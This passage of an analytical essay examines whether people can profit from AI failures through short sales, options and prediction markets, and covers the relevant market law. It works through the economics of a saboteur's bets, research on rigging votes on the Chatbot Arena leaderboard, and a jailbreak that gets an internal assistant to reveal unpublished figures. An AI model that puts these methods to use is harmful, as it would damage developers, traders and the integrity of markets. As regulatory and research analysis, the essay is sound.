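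Telang and Wattal's *Do Security Vulnerability Announcements Impact Software Vendors* used reports from newspapers and industry sources to find that a software vendor lost around 0.6% of its value when a flaw became public. The study dates from the mid-2000s, before companies routinely published long lists of flaws, so investors may care less now.

Together, these studies suggest that an ordinary failure would lower a very large developer's shares by about 1% at most. Reporting bias probably inflates this estimate, because journalists and companies are more likely to report serious incidents. The estimate may still be too low for Anthropic, which sells little besides its models.

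### Alphabet and other single cases

Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% on 8 February 2023, their biggest drop in more than three months, after an advertisement for Bard, Google's new chatbot, included a false answer about the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. This is the best-known example of an AI mistake that appeared to move a share price. Caixin's *Market Mania for Everything AI Faces China, Google Reality Check* (2023) attributes the drop to a disappointing demonstration and concerns about accuracy.

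Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before. Investors were already wondering whether Google would lose its dominance in search, and a poor demonstration would have worried them even without the mistake. The false answer probably contributed to the fall, but nobody can say how much.

The following year, Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google stopped the model from generating pictures of people on 22 February 2024, but the main fall in Alphabet's shares, of more than 4%, came on 26 February. The wider market barely moved that day, so a general sell-off does not explain the fall. But investors had known about the pictures for several days, so they may have been reacting to criticism of Google's management, which had grown over the weekend, or to doubts about the company's ability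 to compete.

In August 2025, technology shares fell after a report from MIT claimed that 95% of companies investing in generative AI were seeing no return. Nvidia fell 3.5% and Palantir, a data analysis company, fell almost 10% (Fortune, 2025). The report attributed the poor returns to how companies used AI rather than to the quality of the models, so it did not describe an AI failure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also recently compared enthusiasm for AI to the dotcom bubble. Investors seem to have worried about demand for the whole industry, which a bad answer from one model would not normally affect.

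False news about a developer can also move its shares. In May 2023, shares in iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, fell sharply after a fake article about it spread online. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Article Causes iFlytek Stock Crash and Sparks Legal Dispute* (2023), someone reportedly wrote the article with a model made by Baidu, an iFlytek competitor. The fall doesn't show how investors would respond to a real fault in iFlytek's models.

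Recent failures at smaller developers would be more useful cases, but many of those companies had no listed shares. For example, xAI was still private when its model Grok published antisemitic posts in July 2025. Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June 2026, also before the company's listing.

### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17. The next day, 20 November, they fell more than 10% before the market opened and closed down 8.5%. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) describes a general retreat from AI shares, caused by the removal of Nvidia's chief executive, fears about interest rates and doubts that AI spending would pay off. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) adds that election results might make data centres harder to approve, and mentions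 Apple's plans for its own AI agent.

Even if a model had failed that day, its effect on Anthropic's share price would have been hard to measure with an event study. Nvidia and AMD each fell by more than 13%, so Anthropic did at least 4.5 percentage points better than either. But before the market opened, contracts on the Nasdaq 100 index were down only 1.8%, and Anthropic was doing more than eight points worse. The abnormal return could be positive or negative, depending on the comparison. Researchers would normally settle this by estimating β from a long series of earlier prices, but Anthropic had only one day of prices, compared with about 2,400 for the average company in Maréchal and colleagues' data.

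Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 13% on 24 November, and the cause was not immediately clear, according to Inquisitr. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that one investor suggested the original price had been too high. An analyst also cited the risk that data centre construction would slow.

The price then recovered just as quickly. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, their second gain of more than 10% in two trading days. They rose another 5.7% on the morning of 2 December. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) lists only one news item from the previous 24 hours, a notice about a lawsuit against Nvidia.

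If a real failure had taken two percentage points off Anthropic's return on 30 November, the shares would still have risen by almost 14%, and a trader who had shorted them that morning would probably have lost money. A trader who shorted the shares and published an invented flaw on 24 November might have made a large profit from the fall in the price, even if every investor had ignored the claim. An investigator who looked only at the timing would wrongly conclude that the claim had caused the fall.

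### How often the bet would win

Suppose that a failure lowers a developer's shares by 2% on average, which is more than most of the studies found for large companies. Suppose also that ordinary daily movements average zero and have a standard deviation of 5%. If they follow a normal distribution, the chance that the shares fall on the day of the failure is

Φ(2 ÷ 5) = Φ(0.4) ≈ 66%

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The shares would have a 50% chance of falling on an ordinary day, so the failure improves the odds from one in two to about two in three. In the remaining third of cases, other news pushes the price up by more than the failure pushes it down.

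A trader could improve the odds by making the same bet on many failures. The average effect grows in proportion to the number of failures, *n*, while the random part grows only with its square root. To be 95% confident that the falls outweigh the rises, the trader needs

0.4 × √*n* ≥ 1.645, so *n* ≥ 16.9

or about 17 failures. As with Hanson's portfolio of sabotage, they would have to be unconnected. A researcher who legally publishes flaws in many companies' products could perhaps find that many over a career, but a saboteur would have to commit 17 crimes without being caught.

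The figures for Anthropic were worse in late November. Inquisitr gives an implied volatility of 96%, the yearly standard deviation at which option prices would be fair. Dividing by the square root of 252, the usual number of trading days in a year, gives about 6% a day. At that volatility, the shares would fall on 63% of failure days, and a trader would need 25 failures.

Most large companies' shares are less volatile, but this may not help the trader. If a failure lowers a company's shares by 0.8%, close to the average for cyber incidents, and the daily standard deviation is 2%, the drop is again 0.4 standard deviations and the trader still needs 17 failures.

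The same arithmetic limits what an investigator can prove. With a daily standard deviation of 5%, a standard test can distinguish a single day's abnormal return from chance only if it is at least about 10% in either direction. A failure that cut a trillion-dollar developer's value by $20 billion, or 2%, could therefore go undetected in an event study. Share prices also have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, so a single large fall is even weaker evidence.

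### The break-even fall

A trader also has to recover the cost of the bet, and one who commits a crime has to weigh the risk of punishment. On 24 November, with Anthropic's shares at $77, one buyer paid $6.85 a share for almost 11,000 put contracts with a strike price of $75, according to Inquisitr. The puts expired in mid-December, and anyone who held them until then would profit only if the shares ended below $68.15, a fall of more than 11%.

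Now suppose a saboteur bets on 100,000 shares, expects a 10% chance of being caught and would pay $5 million to avoid the punishment. The expected punishment is 0.10 × $5 million = $500,000, or $5 a share. For puts that the saboteur holds to expiry,

break-even fall = (share price − strike + premium + expected punishment per share) ÷ share price

= (77 − 75 + 6.85 + 5) ÷ 77 ≈ 18%

The saboteur could instead sell the puts on the day of the failure, while they still had several weeks to run. Under the standard Black–Scholes formula for option prices, a 2% fall in the shares would raise the value of each put by about 65 cents per share, if implied volatility did not change. That is a gain of $65,000 on an outlay of $685,000. A gain of $500,000 would require a fall of almost 13%.

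| Bet on 100,000 shares at $77 | Break-even fall without punishment | Break-even fall with an expected punishment of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Short sale, closed the same day | Just above 0% | 6.5% |
| $75 put, sold the same day | Just above 0% | About 13% |
| $75 put, held to expiry | 11.5% | 18% |

These figures leave out borrowing and trading costs. The middle column applies to a researcher who legally publishes a real flaw and who could profit on average from a 2% fall, but could easily lose on any single bet. A saboteur who shorts 100,000 shares would gain $154,000 on average from the same fall, less than a third of the expected punishment.

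How far the price must fall for the saboteur to break even depends heavily on the size of the bet. If the saboteur shorted only 10,000 shares, the expected punishment would be $50 a share, and the price would have to fall by 65%. With a million shares, the expected punishment would be 50 cents a share, so a 0.65% fall would be enough, and a 2% fall would be profitable on average.

But a short position of a million shares would be worth $77 million, which few people can finance. The equivalent bet in puts would take 10,000 contracts, nearly as many as the largest single options trade reported on 24 November. A trade that large would be easier to notice, and the punishment would probably increase with the profit. The assumed 10% chance of being caught is therefore likely too low for bets large enough to be profitable.

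### Failures that could have larger effects

Bad publicity alone is unlikely to cause a 13% fall. *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) examined 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct and found losses of up to $89.78 million. That would be less than 0.01% of Anthropic's market value of about $1.2 trillion, although a company that large would probably lose more in dollars than the companies in the study.

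Fines would not be enough either. Allmendinger and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices. Almazora reports that Anthropic's shares were trading at roughly 40 times its annual sales, so a fine of 7% of annual sales would be less than 0.2% of the company's value (0.07 ÷ 40). Losing a whole month's sales would cost about the same, if every customer came back.

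A price of 40 times sales makes sense only if investors expect sales to grow a lot. If a failure led them to cut their estimate of all future profits by a tenth, the company's value would also fall by about a tenth. A failure could do that if it stopped a developer from selling its main model for a long time or caused large customers to leave permanently. Government restrictions on what the developer could sell could have the same effect, especially if competitors could still sell similar models.

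Evidence that a developer hid a serious failure could be even more damaging, because investors may suspect that it has hidden more problems and stop trusting its other safety claims and its accounts.

In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video of the accident. Cruise stopped its driverless service and recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in 2024. Investors who wanted to bet against Cruise could only short General Motors, a much larger company.

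A saboteur has little control over these larger effects. An outsider might cause a model to fail, but the government decides whether to restrict it, customers decide whether to leave, and only the developer can conceal what happened. A short seller who discovers that a developer has already hidden a serious failure is in a much better position, because the concealment is both real and the most damaging part of the story, and the developer cannot fix it with an update.

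## Prediction markets on AI events

An event contract can pay out on an AI failure even if the developer's share price does not move. The event can be as narrow as one product release or one outage. Anyone who controls the event also controls the payout, which can make the contract easier to manipulate than a share price.

Suppose contracts that pay $1 if a developer's chatbot goes offline before Friday cost 20 cents each. An engineer who could cause an outage buys 100,000 of them for $20,000. If the engineer's plan raises the chance of an outage from 20% to 90%, the expected profit is

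0.90 × $100,000 − $20,000 = $70,000

The engineer would have to short $3.5 million of the developer's shares to make as much on average from a 2% fall, and other news could still turn the profit into a loss.

But the engineer would struggle to buy that many contracts at 20 cents. Macey and Enriques report that all the outstanding contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi's American platforms are worth less than $500 million, and that sum covers thousands of questions. A large order in a small market pushes up the price. If the engineer paid an average of 45 cents, the expected profit would fall to $45,000. That may be too little to interest a hedge fund, but it is a lot of money to many people who could cause an outage.

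### AI contracts and their settlement rules

Trading on exchanges registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to Macey and Enriques. Those exchanges listed about 220 event contracts in 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone. The Information describes markets about AI products as common on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest platforms. AI contracts account for a small share of trading, around $20 million in August 2025 according to The Wall Street Journal, though the figure for late 2026 could be very different.

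The contracts differ in what settles them and in who could influence the result:

| Question | What settles it | Who could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Which company has the top model on a fixed date? | A public leaderboard | Voters, developers and the leaderboard's operator |
| Will a developer release a product by a fixed date? | The developer's announcement, or public access to the product | The developer's managers and engineers |
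| Will two companies, such as SpaceX and Tesla, merge by the end of the year? | An official announcement | Directors, large shareholders and regulators |
| Will a website suffer an outage on a fixed date? | A status page or news reports | Employees, suppliers and attackers |

Macey and Enriques discuss contracts on website outages in general but don't name one on an AI service. The other kinds of contract are closer to what traders can already buy.

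The wording of a settlement rule can affect a bet's payout as much as the event does. If a contract pays when a developer "releases" a model, traders may disagree about whether a preview for 500 customers counts. The employee who writes the announcement could then decide the bet by choosing between "preview" and "release", without changing the product or its launch date.

### Contracts that settle on a model ranking

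Among the most popular AI contracts are those on which company will have the top model at the end of a month. In 2025, Polymarket's versions paid out according to the scores on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard later renamed LMArena, at a set time on the last day. A visitor to the site types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, which imply that

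chance that model A beats model B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A model that leads by five points should win 50.7% of its comparisons with the runner-up. Users could hardly tell the two apart, but a contract on the leader pays a dollar and one on the runner-up pays nothing.

Creating a small lead takes few votes. If a leaderboard had only two models, tied at 10,000 votes each, about 290 extra votes for one of them would put it five points ahead.

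In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic attack on a simulated, offline version of Chatbot Arena. They showed that an attacker could identify the model behind an anonymous answer with more than 95% accuracy and then vote consistently for or against that model. Roughly 1,000 votes were enough to change the ranking.

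*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of rigged votes could be enough to raise a model's ranking. Votes on other pairs of models could also move the target up or down, because the scores depend on one another. An attacker therefore did not have to rely on the roughly 1% of new comparisons that involved the target.

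Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on defences. The site already had protection against bots, limits on how fast people could vote and a way of detecting malicious users. The team proposed adding logins and another test to tell people from software. Their analysis suggested that the defences together would make an attack much more expensive.

The estimates from early 2025 are therefore probably too low for a leaderboard with all of these defences. But AI agents have become much better at using websites as a person would, which makes automated votes harder to recognise. Nobody appears to have published a new estimate that allows for both changes, so the current cost of moving a top model by one place is unknown.

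A trader also needs the false ranking to last only until the contract settles. If the leaderboard's operator removes the suspicious votes a day later, the prediction market may already have paid out. A contract would be harder to manipulate if it used the average score over a month and returned everyone's money when the lead was smaller than the margin of error. Traders might find that contract less exciting, because many months would have no winner.

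Developers can influence a ranking without casting any votes. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 model, tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The version the public could download ranked far lower. Meta had good commercial reasons to want a high ranking, and nothing suggests that a bet was involved. But an employee who knew about such a submission in advance could have bet on its success, and an employee who chose the submission date could have influenced which month's contract paid out.

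### Knowing the result and changing it

Macey and Enriques distinguish between traders who know how an event will turn out and traders who can affect it. Trading on an employer's secrets wrongs the employer, even if the result is already fixed. Someone who can change the result may not have stolen any information, but the bet gives them a financial reason to behave differently.

In the best-documented case involving an AI developer's secrets, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges on 27 May 2026 against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer based in Switzerland. He allegedly used confidential data to bet on Google's annual "Year in Search" rankings, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026) reports that he correctly bet on the singer D4vd as the most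 searched person of 2025, when Polymarket's prices put the chance near zero. Google published the rankings in December 2025, and his account, AlphaRaccoon, made about $1.2 million.

Prosecutors charged a Google engineer accused of insider trading on Polymarket with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the CFTC filed a civil complaint. Google put him on leave. In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

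Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) notes that this was the first such case against an employee of a public company, and that the information was unlike the earnings and merger plans in traditional insider-trading cases. Google said the employee had found it with a tool open to all its staff. An AI developer may share release calendars and early test scores that look worthless to a stock trader just as widely, although somebody could use either to bet on a prediction market.

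OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the person or describe the trades, and no charges appear to be public. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, a summary of the same report, adds that the data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious around OpenAI events since March 2023. Unusual Whales looked at features such as account age and bet size, so some positions may belong to outsiders who guessed well.

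Secrets can also leak through a company's suppliers. InternetUA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному гравцю $22 тис* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that American authorities were preparing to charge an employee of the accounting network KPMG. Nineteen linked Polymarket accounts had bet on whether 18 of KPMG's audit clients, including Wells Fargo and Home Depot, would beat forecasts for their quarterly results. They won 41 of 42 bets and made about $22,000. The same accounts did much worse on companies with other auditors, so general forecasting skill is an unlikely explanation. AI developers also share unpublished information with outsiders, including safety testers and cloud providers.

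The Google engineer allegedly knew the result of a ranking that he could not change. Gannon Van Dyke, an American special forces soldier, may have been able to influence the outcome of his alleged bet. *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he allegedly bet $33,000 that a raid to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, would take place, and collected roughly $400,000 when it did. Prosecutors say that he helped plan the raid and took part in it. He has pleaded not guilty. His alleged bet rewarded him for carrying out his orders, but a soldier who had bet against the raid would have had a reason to sabotage it. An engineer who bets that a model will miss its release date has a similar reason to delay the release.

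George Santos, a former member of Congress, traded on an event he controlled, so he didn't need to steal information. In February 2026 he traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address, and tried to move the price by posting misleading messages about his plans. In July the CFTC ordered him to give up about $17,570 and pay a $17,500 penalty, and banned him from trading for three years. Macey and Enriques also describe a cryptocurrency executive who, during an earnings call, read out every word that people had bet he would say.

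### The case for letting insiders trade

Robin Hanson, who helped develop the theory behind prediction markets, told Roytburg that insiders should trade because the purpose of a market is to inform decisions: "You want the most accurate prices." Suppose a developer's engineers know its next model has failed an important safety test. If they bet against an on-time release, the price of the release contract falls, and customers who had planned to switch to the new model learn that they should wait.

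Hanson accepts that organisations may use contracts to protect their secrets, and he does not dispute that the soldier's alleged bet endangered a military operation. He objects that the law now makes everyone help keep those secrets. He compares traders to journalists, who are free to look for facts an organisation wants to hide. By his reasoning, a law that bars government employees from trading on prediction markets should also bar them from talking to reporters.

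Trading on inside knowledge of a failed test differs from leaking it to a journalist. A source who tells a reporter informs the public and usually earns nothing, whereas a trader earns more by buying before anyone else finds out. The trader, unlike the source, can also profit if the next test fails.

Evidence about who makes prediction markets accurate also weakens Hanson's argument. Macey and Enriques cite a study of Polymarket by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, which found that most of the accuracy came from about 3% of accounts, whose owners were good at analysing public information. Accounts that appeared to belong to insiders produced only 0.2% of trading volume and traded in 6% of markets. Keeping insiders out would therefore do little harm to the average forecast, but it could do more harm to forecasts of AI releases, since a developer's staff know far more about those than outsiders do.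 The study may also have missed people who traded on a single secret, because it identified insiders partly by their implausibly good records over many bets.

Inside the company, team members may also withhold what they know from colleagues so that they can profit from it in a market, as Hanson himself warns in his chapter in Hahn and Tetlock's book. An engineer who finds a dangerous fault should report it that day, but might wait a few days if building a position first could make them $10,000. The developer might respond by telling fewer employees about test results, which would leave fewer people able to notice a mistake.

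Macey and Enriques take a position between Hanson's and a general ban. They would punish people who break a duty of confidence, but would let researchers trade on facts they discover lawfully. They are much stricter about traders who can influence the event.

### Macey and Enriques's proposal

Under one proposal, a contract is corruption-prone if some traders can materially influence the event that decides the payout, either directly or through other people, whether or not anyone has cheated. Its proponents want regulators and exchanges to presume that such contracts should not exist, because withholding a contract is easier than proving afterwards why someone acted.

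Life insurance law offers one model for restricting bets on AI events. A woman who depends on her husband's income can insure his life, because the payout would replace income she had lost. A stranger who bought the same policy would simply gain from his death. The British Parliament made policies like the stranger's void in 1774, and American courts adopted a similar rule. Such a policy is void even if the stranger does nothing to cause the death.

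The comparison with insurance works well for an outage. Suppose a shop would lose $10,000 in sales if its AI ordering system went offline for a day. A contract that paid the shop $10,000 would cover the loss and give its owner no reason to cause the outage. A stranger with the same contract would gain $10,000 from the outage, as would the owner if the contract paid $20,000. Macey and Enriques note that the law similarly bars people from insuring a house against fire for twice its value.

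They would allow exceptions for contracts that businesses need to protect against real losses. Exchanges could also rebut the presumption with safeguards, such as independent checks on the result, limits on bet size or a ban on trading by people who can affect the event. Contracts on aggregate outcomes that nobody controls would remain available.

Under this test, a contract on whether an AI service goes offline on Friday should not be listed, unless it mainly protects customers. The presumption against listing would also apply to a contract on a release date, because a few managers can choose the date and many engineers can delay it. A contract on how many American businesses use AI at the end of the year would probably pass. Rankings are harder to classify. Macey and Enriques would tolerate a contract on a magazine's person of the year, since the few editors who choose are easy to monitor.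 Voters on a model leaderboard are harder to monitor, because there are thousands of them, they are anonymous, and a dishonest vote looks the same as an honest one.

Other lawyers would rather punish manipulation than remove contracts. Turk, Holden and Haugh, cited by Macey and Enriques, would treat any manipulation of an outcome as an automatic violation and enforce the rule aggressively. This would preserve useful forecasts, but investigators would have to recognise manipulation before they could punish it. In 2025, prosecutors accused two American baseball pitchers of rigging individual throws so that bettors could win. Such cheating is hard to detect because pitchers often miss the target by accident. Software releases are also delayed for ordinary reasons, so an engineer who deliberately caused a week's delay might never attract suspicion.

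Excluding contracts on AI events can also mean losing useful forecasts. A forecast of when a powerful AI model will appear, for example, could help customers, competitors and governments prepare. Macey and Enriques think little is lost when an exchange refuses a contract on a narrow event, but this is more plausible for the first pitch of a baseball game than for the release of a powerful model. The case for exclusion is strongest for outages and other harmful events, because those contracts reward someone for hurting people who have made no bet. Even then, an American rule might not stop a crypto platform abroad from offering the same contracts.

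This dispute is older than AI contracts. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency planned a prediction market on events in the Middle East, but cancelled it within days of the press finding out. Critics said terrorists could bet on an attack and then carry it out. Macey and Enriques think the critics were right about a contract on a biological attack but wrong about one on a change of government in Iran, which no ordinary trader could bring about.

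### Hanson's position limit

Hanson's chapter offers an alternative to banning either the contract or the insider. It is the limit mentioned earlier, for a company with an internal market on whether a project will meet its deadline. Each employee would gain at least $200 in professional reputation from finishing on time, and the company decides that an incentive of $100 is enough to prevent sabotage, so

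largest safe payout on a delay = $200 − $100 = $100

An employee with no other bets can therefore pay $50 for a contract that pays $100 if the project is late. The employee's position is then:

| | Project on time | Project late |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | $200 | $0 |
| Cost of the contract | −$50 | −$50 |
| Payout | $0 | $100 |
| Total | $150 | $50 |

The employee is still $100 better off if the project finishes on time. The contract's price does not affect this difference, because the employee pays it either way. With two contracts, the employee would have $100 in both cases and no financial reason to care about the deadline. With three, the employee would be $100 better off if the project were late.

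Some employees may gain nothing from a project's success, perhaps because they are about to leave. Hanson suggests giving them a bonus if the project finishes on time, and letting them bet on a delay only until those bets cancel out the bonus. An engineer who doubts the schedule could then reveal those doubts by trading, without profiting from a delay. A complete ban on insiders would keep the engineer's doubts out of the market.

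The scheme depends on the company knowing about all of an employee's interests. Hanson acknowledges that people might use several accounts or share profits with somebody else. Profit sharing is the more serious problem. Ten employees who each held one contract would lose more from a delay than they would win, even if they pooled their money. But an outsider with contracts that pay $1,000 on a delay could offer one employee $300 to cause it, which is more than the $200 in reputation that the employee would lose. The company can keep outsiders out of its internal market, but it can't control who trades on Polymarket.

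An AI developer would also have to include shares, put options and inverse funds in the calculation. An engineer could obey a $100 limit on event contracts while holding puts that gain $50,000 if the release fails. The developer can also only estimate the value of a good reputation, and the people who value their reputation least are the most likely to sabotage a project. Position limits therefore seem more useful for running a small internal forecast than for stopping a determined saboteur.

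In early 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both barred employees from trading contracts tied to their employers, candidates from betting on their own races, and athletes from betting on their own leagues. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025, and that the company says it passed that number in the first quarter of 2026. The employment rule covers an AI developer's engineers but does not clearly cover contractors, hackers or members of the public who vote on a leaderboard.

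### The regulator's proposal of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 the CFTC proposed rules on which event contracts its registered exchanges may offer, and published them two days later as *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Existing law lets the agency prohibit contracts that are contrary to the public interest and involve certain activities, including unlawful acts, terrorism, assassination, war and gaming. The proposal explains how the agency would use that power.

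The CFTC would first ask whether a contract is an event contract that the law covers, then whether it involves one of the listed activities, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Event Contracts on Prediction Markets*. It would consider the public interest only if the contract met both conditions. Mayer Brown's *Sports Speculation and the Public Interest* (2026) lists several kinds of contracts that would generally fall outside this review, including those on economic indicators, elections and the results of award contests.

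Many AI contracts might also fall outside the rule. Releasing a model late is not unlawful, and neither is topping a leaderboard, which a lawyer could perhaps describe as an award contest. A contract on whether hackers will shut down a chatbot would be easier to bring within the rule because it directly concerns a crime. A contract on an outage from any cause would be harder to bring within it.

For contracts outside the review, the agency could still rely on the rule that registered exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. That rule would apply to contracts on a release date or a ranking even if no listed activity were involved. Macey and Enriques welcome the proposal's distinction between narrow outcomes that individuals can influence and broader ones that they cannot. They object to treating possible insider trading as a separate reason to reject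 a contract, because trading by people with better information usually makes the forecast more accurate.

Public comments were due by 27 July, according to Mayer Brown's *The Odds Are In* (2026). No final rule appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the proposal does not yet bind any exchange.

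## What market law allows and forbids

Neither American nor European law stops people from profiting when an AI developer has bad news. Apart from the rules on which event contracts exchanges may list, the law mainly prohibits traders from deceiving people, breaking promises of confidentiality or damaging computers.

### The main rules

Rule 10b-5 has three parts, which the federal appeals court in New York set out in *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009). The rule forbids schemes to defraud, false or misleading statements about important facts, and any practice that operates as a fraud or deceit. A literally true statement can still mislead if it leaves out a fact that readers need to understand it. To violate the rule, a person must act intentionally or recklessly, and the conduct must be connected with the purchase or sale of a security.

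Several other laws can apply to the same events:

| Law | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Section 9(a) of the US Securities Exchange Act | Trades that fake market activity, or that move a price in order to draw other people into trading; lies that a buyer or seller tells for the same purpose |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Fraud in connection with commodities and derivatives, including event contracts |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering a computer without permission, or intentionally damaging one |
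| US wire fraud statute | Using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | Trading on inside information, disclosing it improperly, and manipulating prices |

The CFTC modelled Rule 180.1 on Rule 10b-5. According to *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026), a trader need not reveal private information just because it might affect a contract's price. Trading on it is generally unlawful only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. Exchanges can adopt stricter rules for their own customers.

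The European regulation defines inside information as precise, unpublished information about a company or its securities that would probably have a significant effect on the price. Anyone who has such information, and knows or ought to know that it is inside information, may not trade on it. Unlike American law, the regulation applies even if the trader owes no one a duty. It covers securities that trade on a European venue, wherever the trader lives. Anthropic's main listing is on the Nasdaq, but the regulation would cover its shares if they also traded in Germany, as many large American companies' shares do.

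### Why people may usually trade on their own research

American courts once came close to requiring that everyone in the market have the same information. In 1968 the Second Circuit wrote that investors could justifiably expect relatively equal access to important facts. Macey and Enriques object that such a rule treats a trader who spent years on research like one who broke into a colleague's filing cabinet. It would also remove the reward for doing research.

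In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that traders must have equal access to information. Vincent Chiarella worked for a financial printer, deduced from confidential documents which companies were takeover targets, and bought their shares. The court held that a trader's silence is fraud only if the trader has a duty to speak, and that possessing nonpublic information does not by itself create that duty. Chiarella owed no such duty to the strangers who sold him their shares.

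Insider-trading cases depend on a breach of duty. Under the classical theory, an insider who trades their own company's shares deceives its shareholders, whom the insider has a duty to inform. Under the misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the trader deceives whoever entrusted them with the information. O'Hagan was a lawyer who bought shares in a company that his firm's client planned to take over. A person who receives a tip can also be liable if the source broke a duty for a personal benefit and the recipient knew or should have known.

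A researcher who finds a flaw in a public chatbot is in none of these positions, because the researcher produced the information and owes the developer's shareholders nothing. Whoever buys the shares from the researcher still loses money when the flaw becomes public. Macey and Enriques reply that most buyers in such trades had their own reasons to trade that day, and that they pay a slightly lower price because informed traders are selling. This is true of a pension fund that would have bought anyway, but not of someone who bought only because the price had dipped.

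### Information that a hacker obtained

Oleksandr Dorozhko, a Ukrainian, bet against the shares of IMS Health, an American company with which he had no connection. In October 2007 he opened an American brokerage account and deposited $42,500. IMS planned to announce its earnings after the market closed on 17 October. At 2:15 that afternoon, a hacker downloaded the figures from a server at Thomson Financial, which was managing the release. Thirty-seven minutes later, Dorozhko began spending almost all of his money on IMS put options.

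The earnings were 28% below analysts' expectations, and the shares fell by about 28% when the market opened the next morning. Dorozhko sold all his puts within six minutes, for a profit of $286,457. His broker reported the trades to the SEC, which alleged that he was the hacker.

The trial judge refused to keep the profits frozen. Dorozhko was an outsider who owed no duty to IMS or Thomson, so in her view the hacking was not deceptive under securities law, whatever other laws it broke. The Second Circuit disagreed, because fraud requires a duty to speak only when the accused stayed silent, not when they lied. The court considered it "plainly deceptive" to steal confidential information by pretending to be somebody else. It was less sure that exploiting a weakness in software is deceptive rather than "mere theft". It sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the hacker had lied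 to get in.

Under this distinction, a thief who logs in with a stolen password and trades on what they find has probably committed securities fraud, while one who gets the same document through a software bug may not have, even though investors are no better off. Both have probably broken computer-misuse law. Arnold & Porter (2009), a law firm, notes that the ruling lets the SEC pursue conduct that prosecutors more often charge under the computer fraud statute.

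The argument continued after the ruling. In 2015, American authorities brought securities fraud charges against hackers who had stolen unpublished press releases and traders who had paid for them. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud* accepts that this was serious misconduct but questions whether it was insider trading. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2021) argues that American insider-trading law is poorly suited to data breaches.

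AI systems make the line between lying and theft harder to draw. Suppose an outsider gets a developer's internal assistant to reveal unpublished sales figures, then trades on them. The legal answer could depend on the wording of the jailbreak. Typing "I am the finance chief" is claiming a false identity, much like using a stolen password. Getting the same result with a meaningless string of characters looks more like exploiting a software bug.

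### A researcher who publishes a jailbreak

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in a model that anyone can use, shorts the developer's shares and publishes an accurate description of the jailbreak. American law allows this because the researcher has deceived nobody. Jailbreaking the model may violate the developer's terms of use, so the researcher could lose their user account or face a lawsuit, but breaking a contract is not in itself securities fraud.

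Trading may be illegal if the researcher joined a reward programme whose terms require secrecy. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-2, an agreement to keep information confidential creates a duty of trust, and secretly trading on that information can breach it. A researcher who poses as a customer to get access to an unreleased model faces a separate risk under *Dorozhko*.

European law is less favorable to the researcher. Under the regulation's preamble, research based on publicly available data is not in itself inside information. A chatbot that anyone can use is arguably public, but a weakness in it that only one person knows about may not be. The researcher would also have to disclose the short position, because the regulation's examples of manipulation include taking a position in a security, voicing an opinion about it in the media and profiting from the effect without properly disclosing the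 position. American law has no such general rule for independent researchers, but they must not lie about their trades, as prosecutors argued that Andrew Left did.

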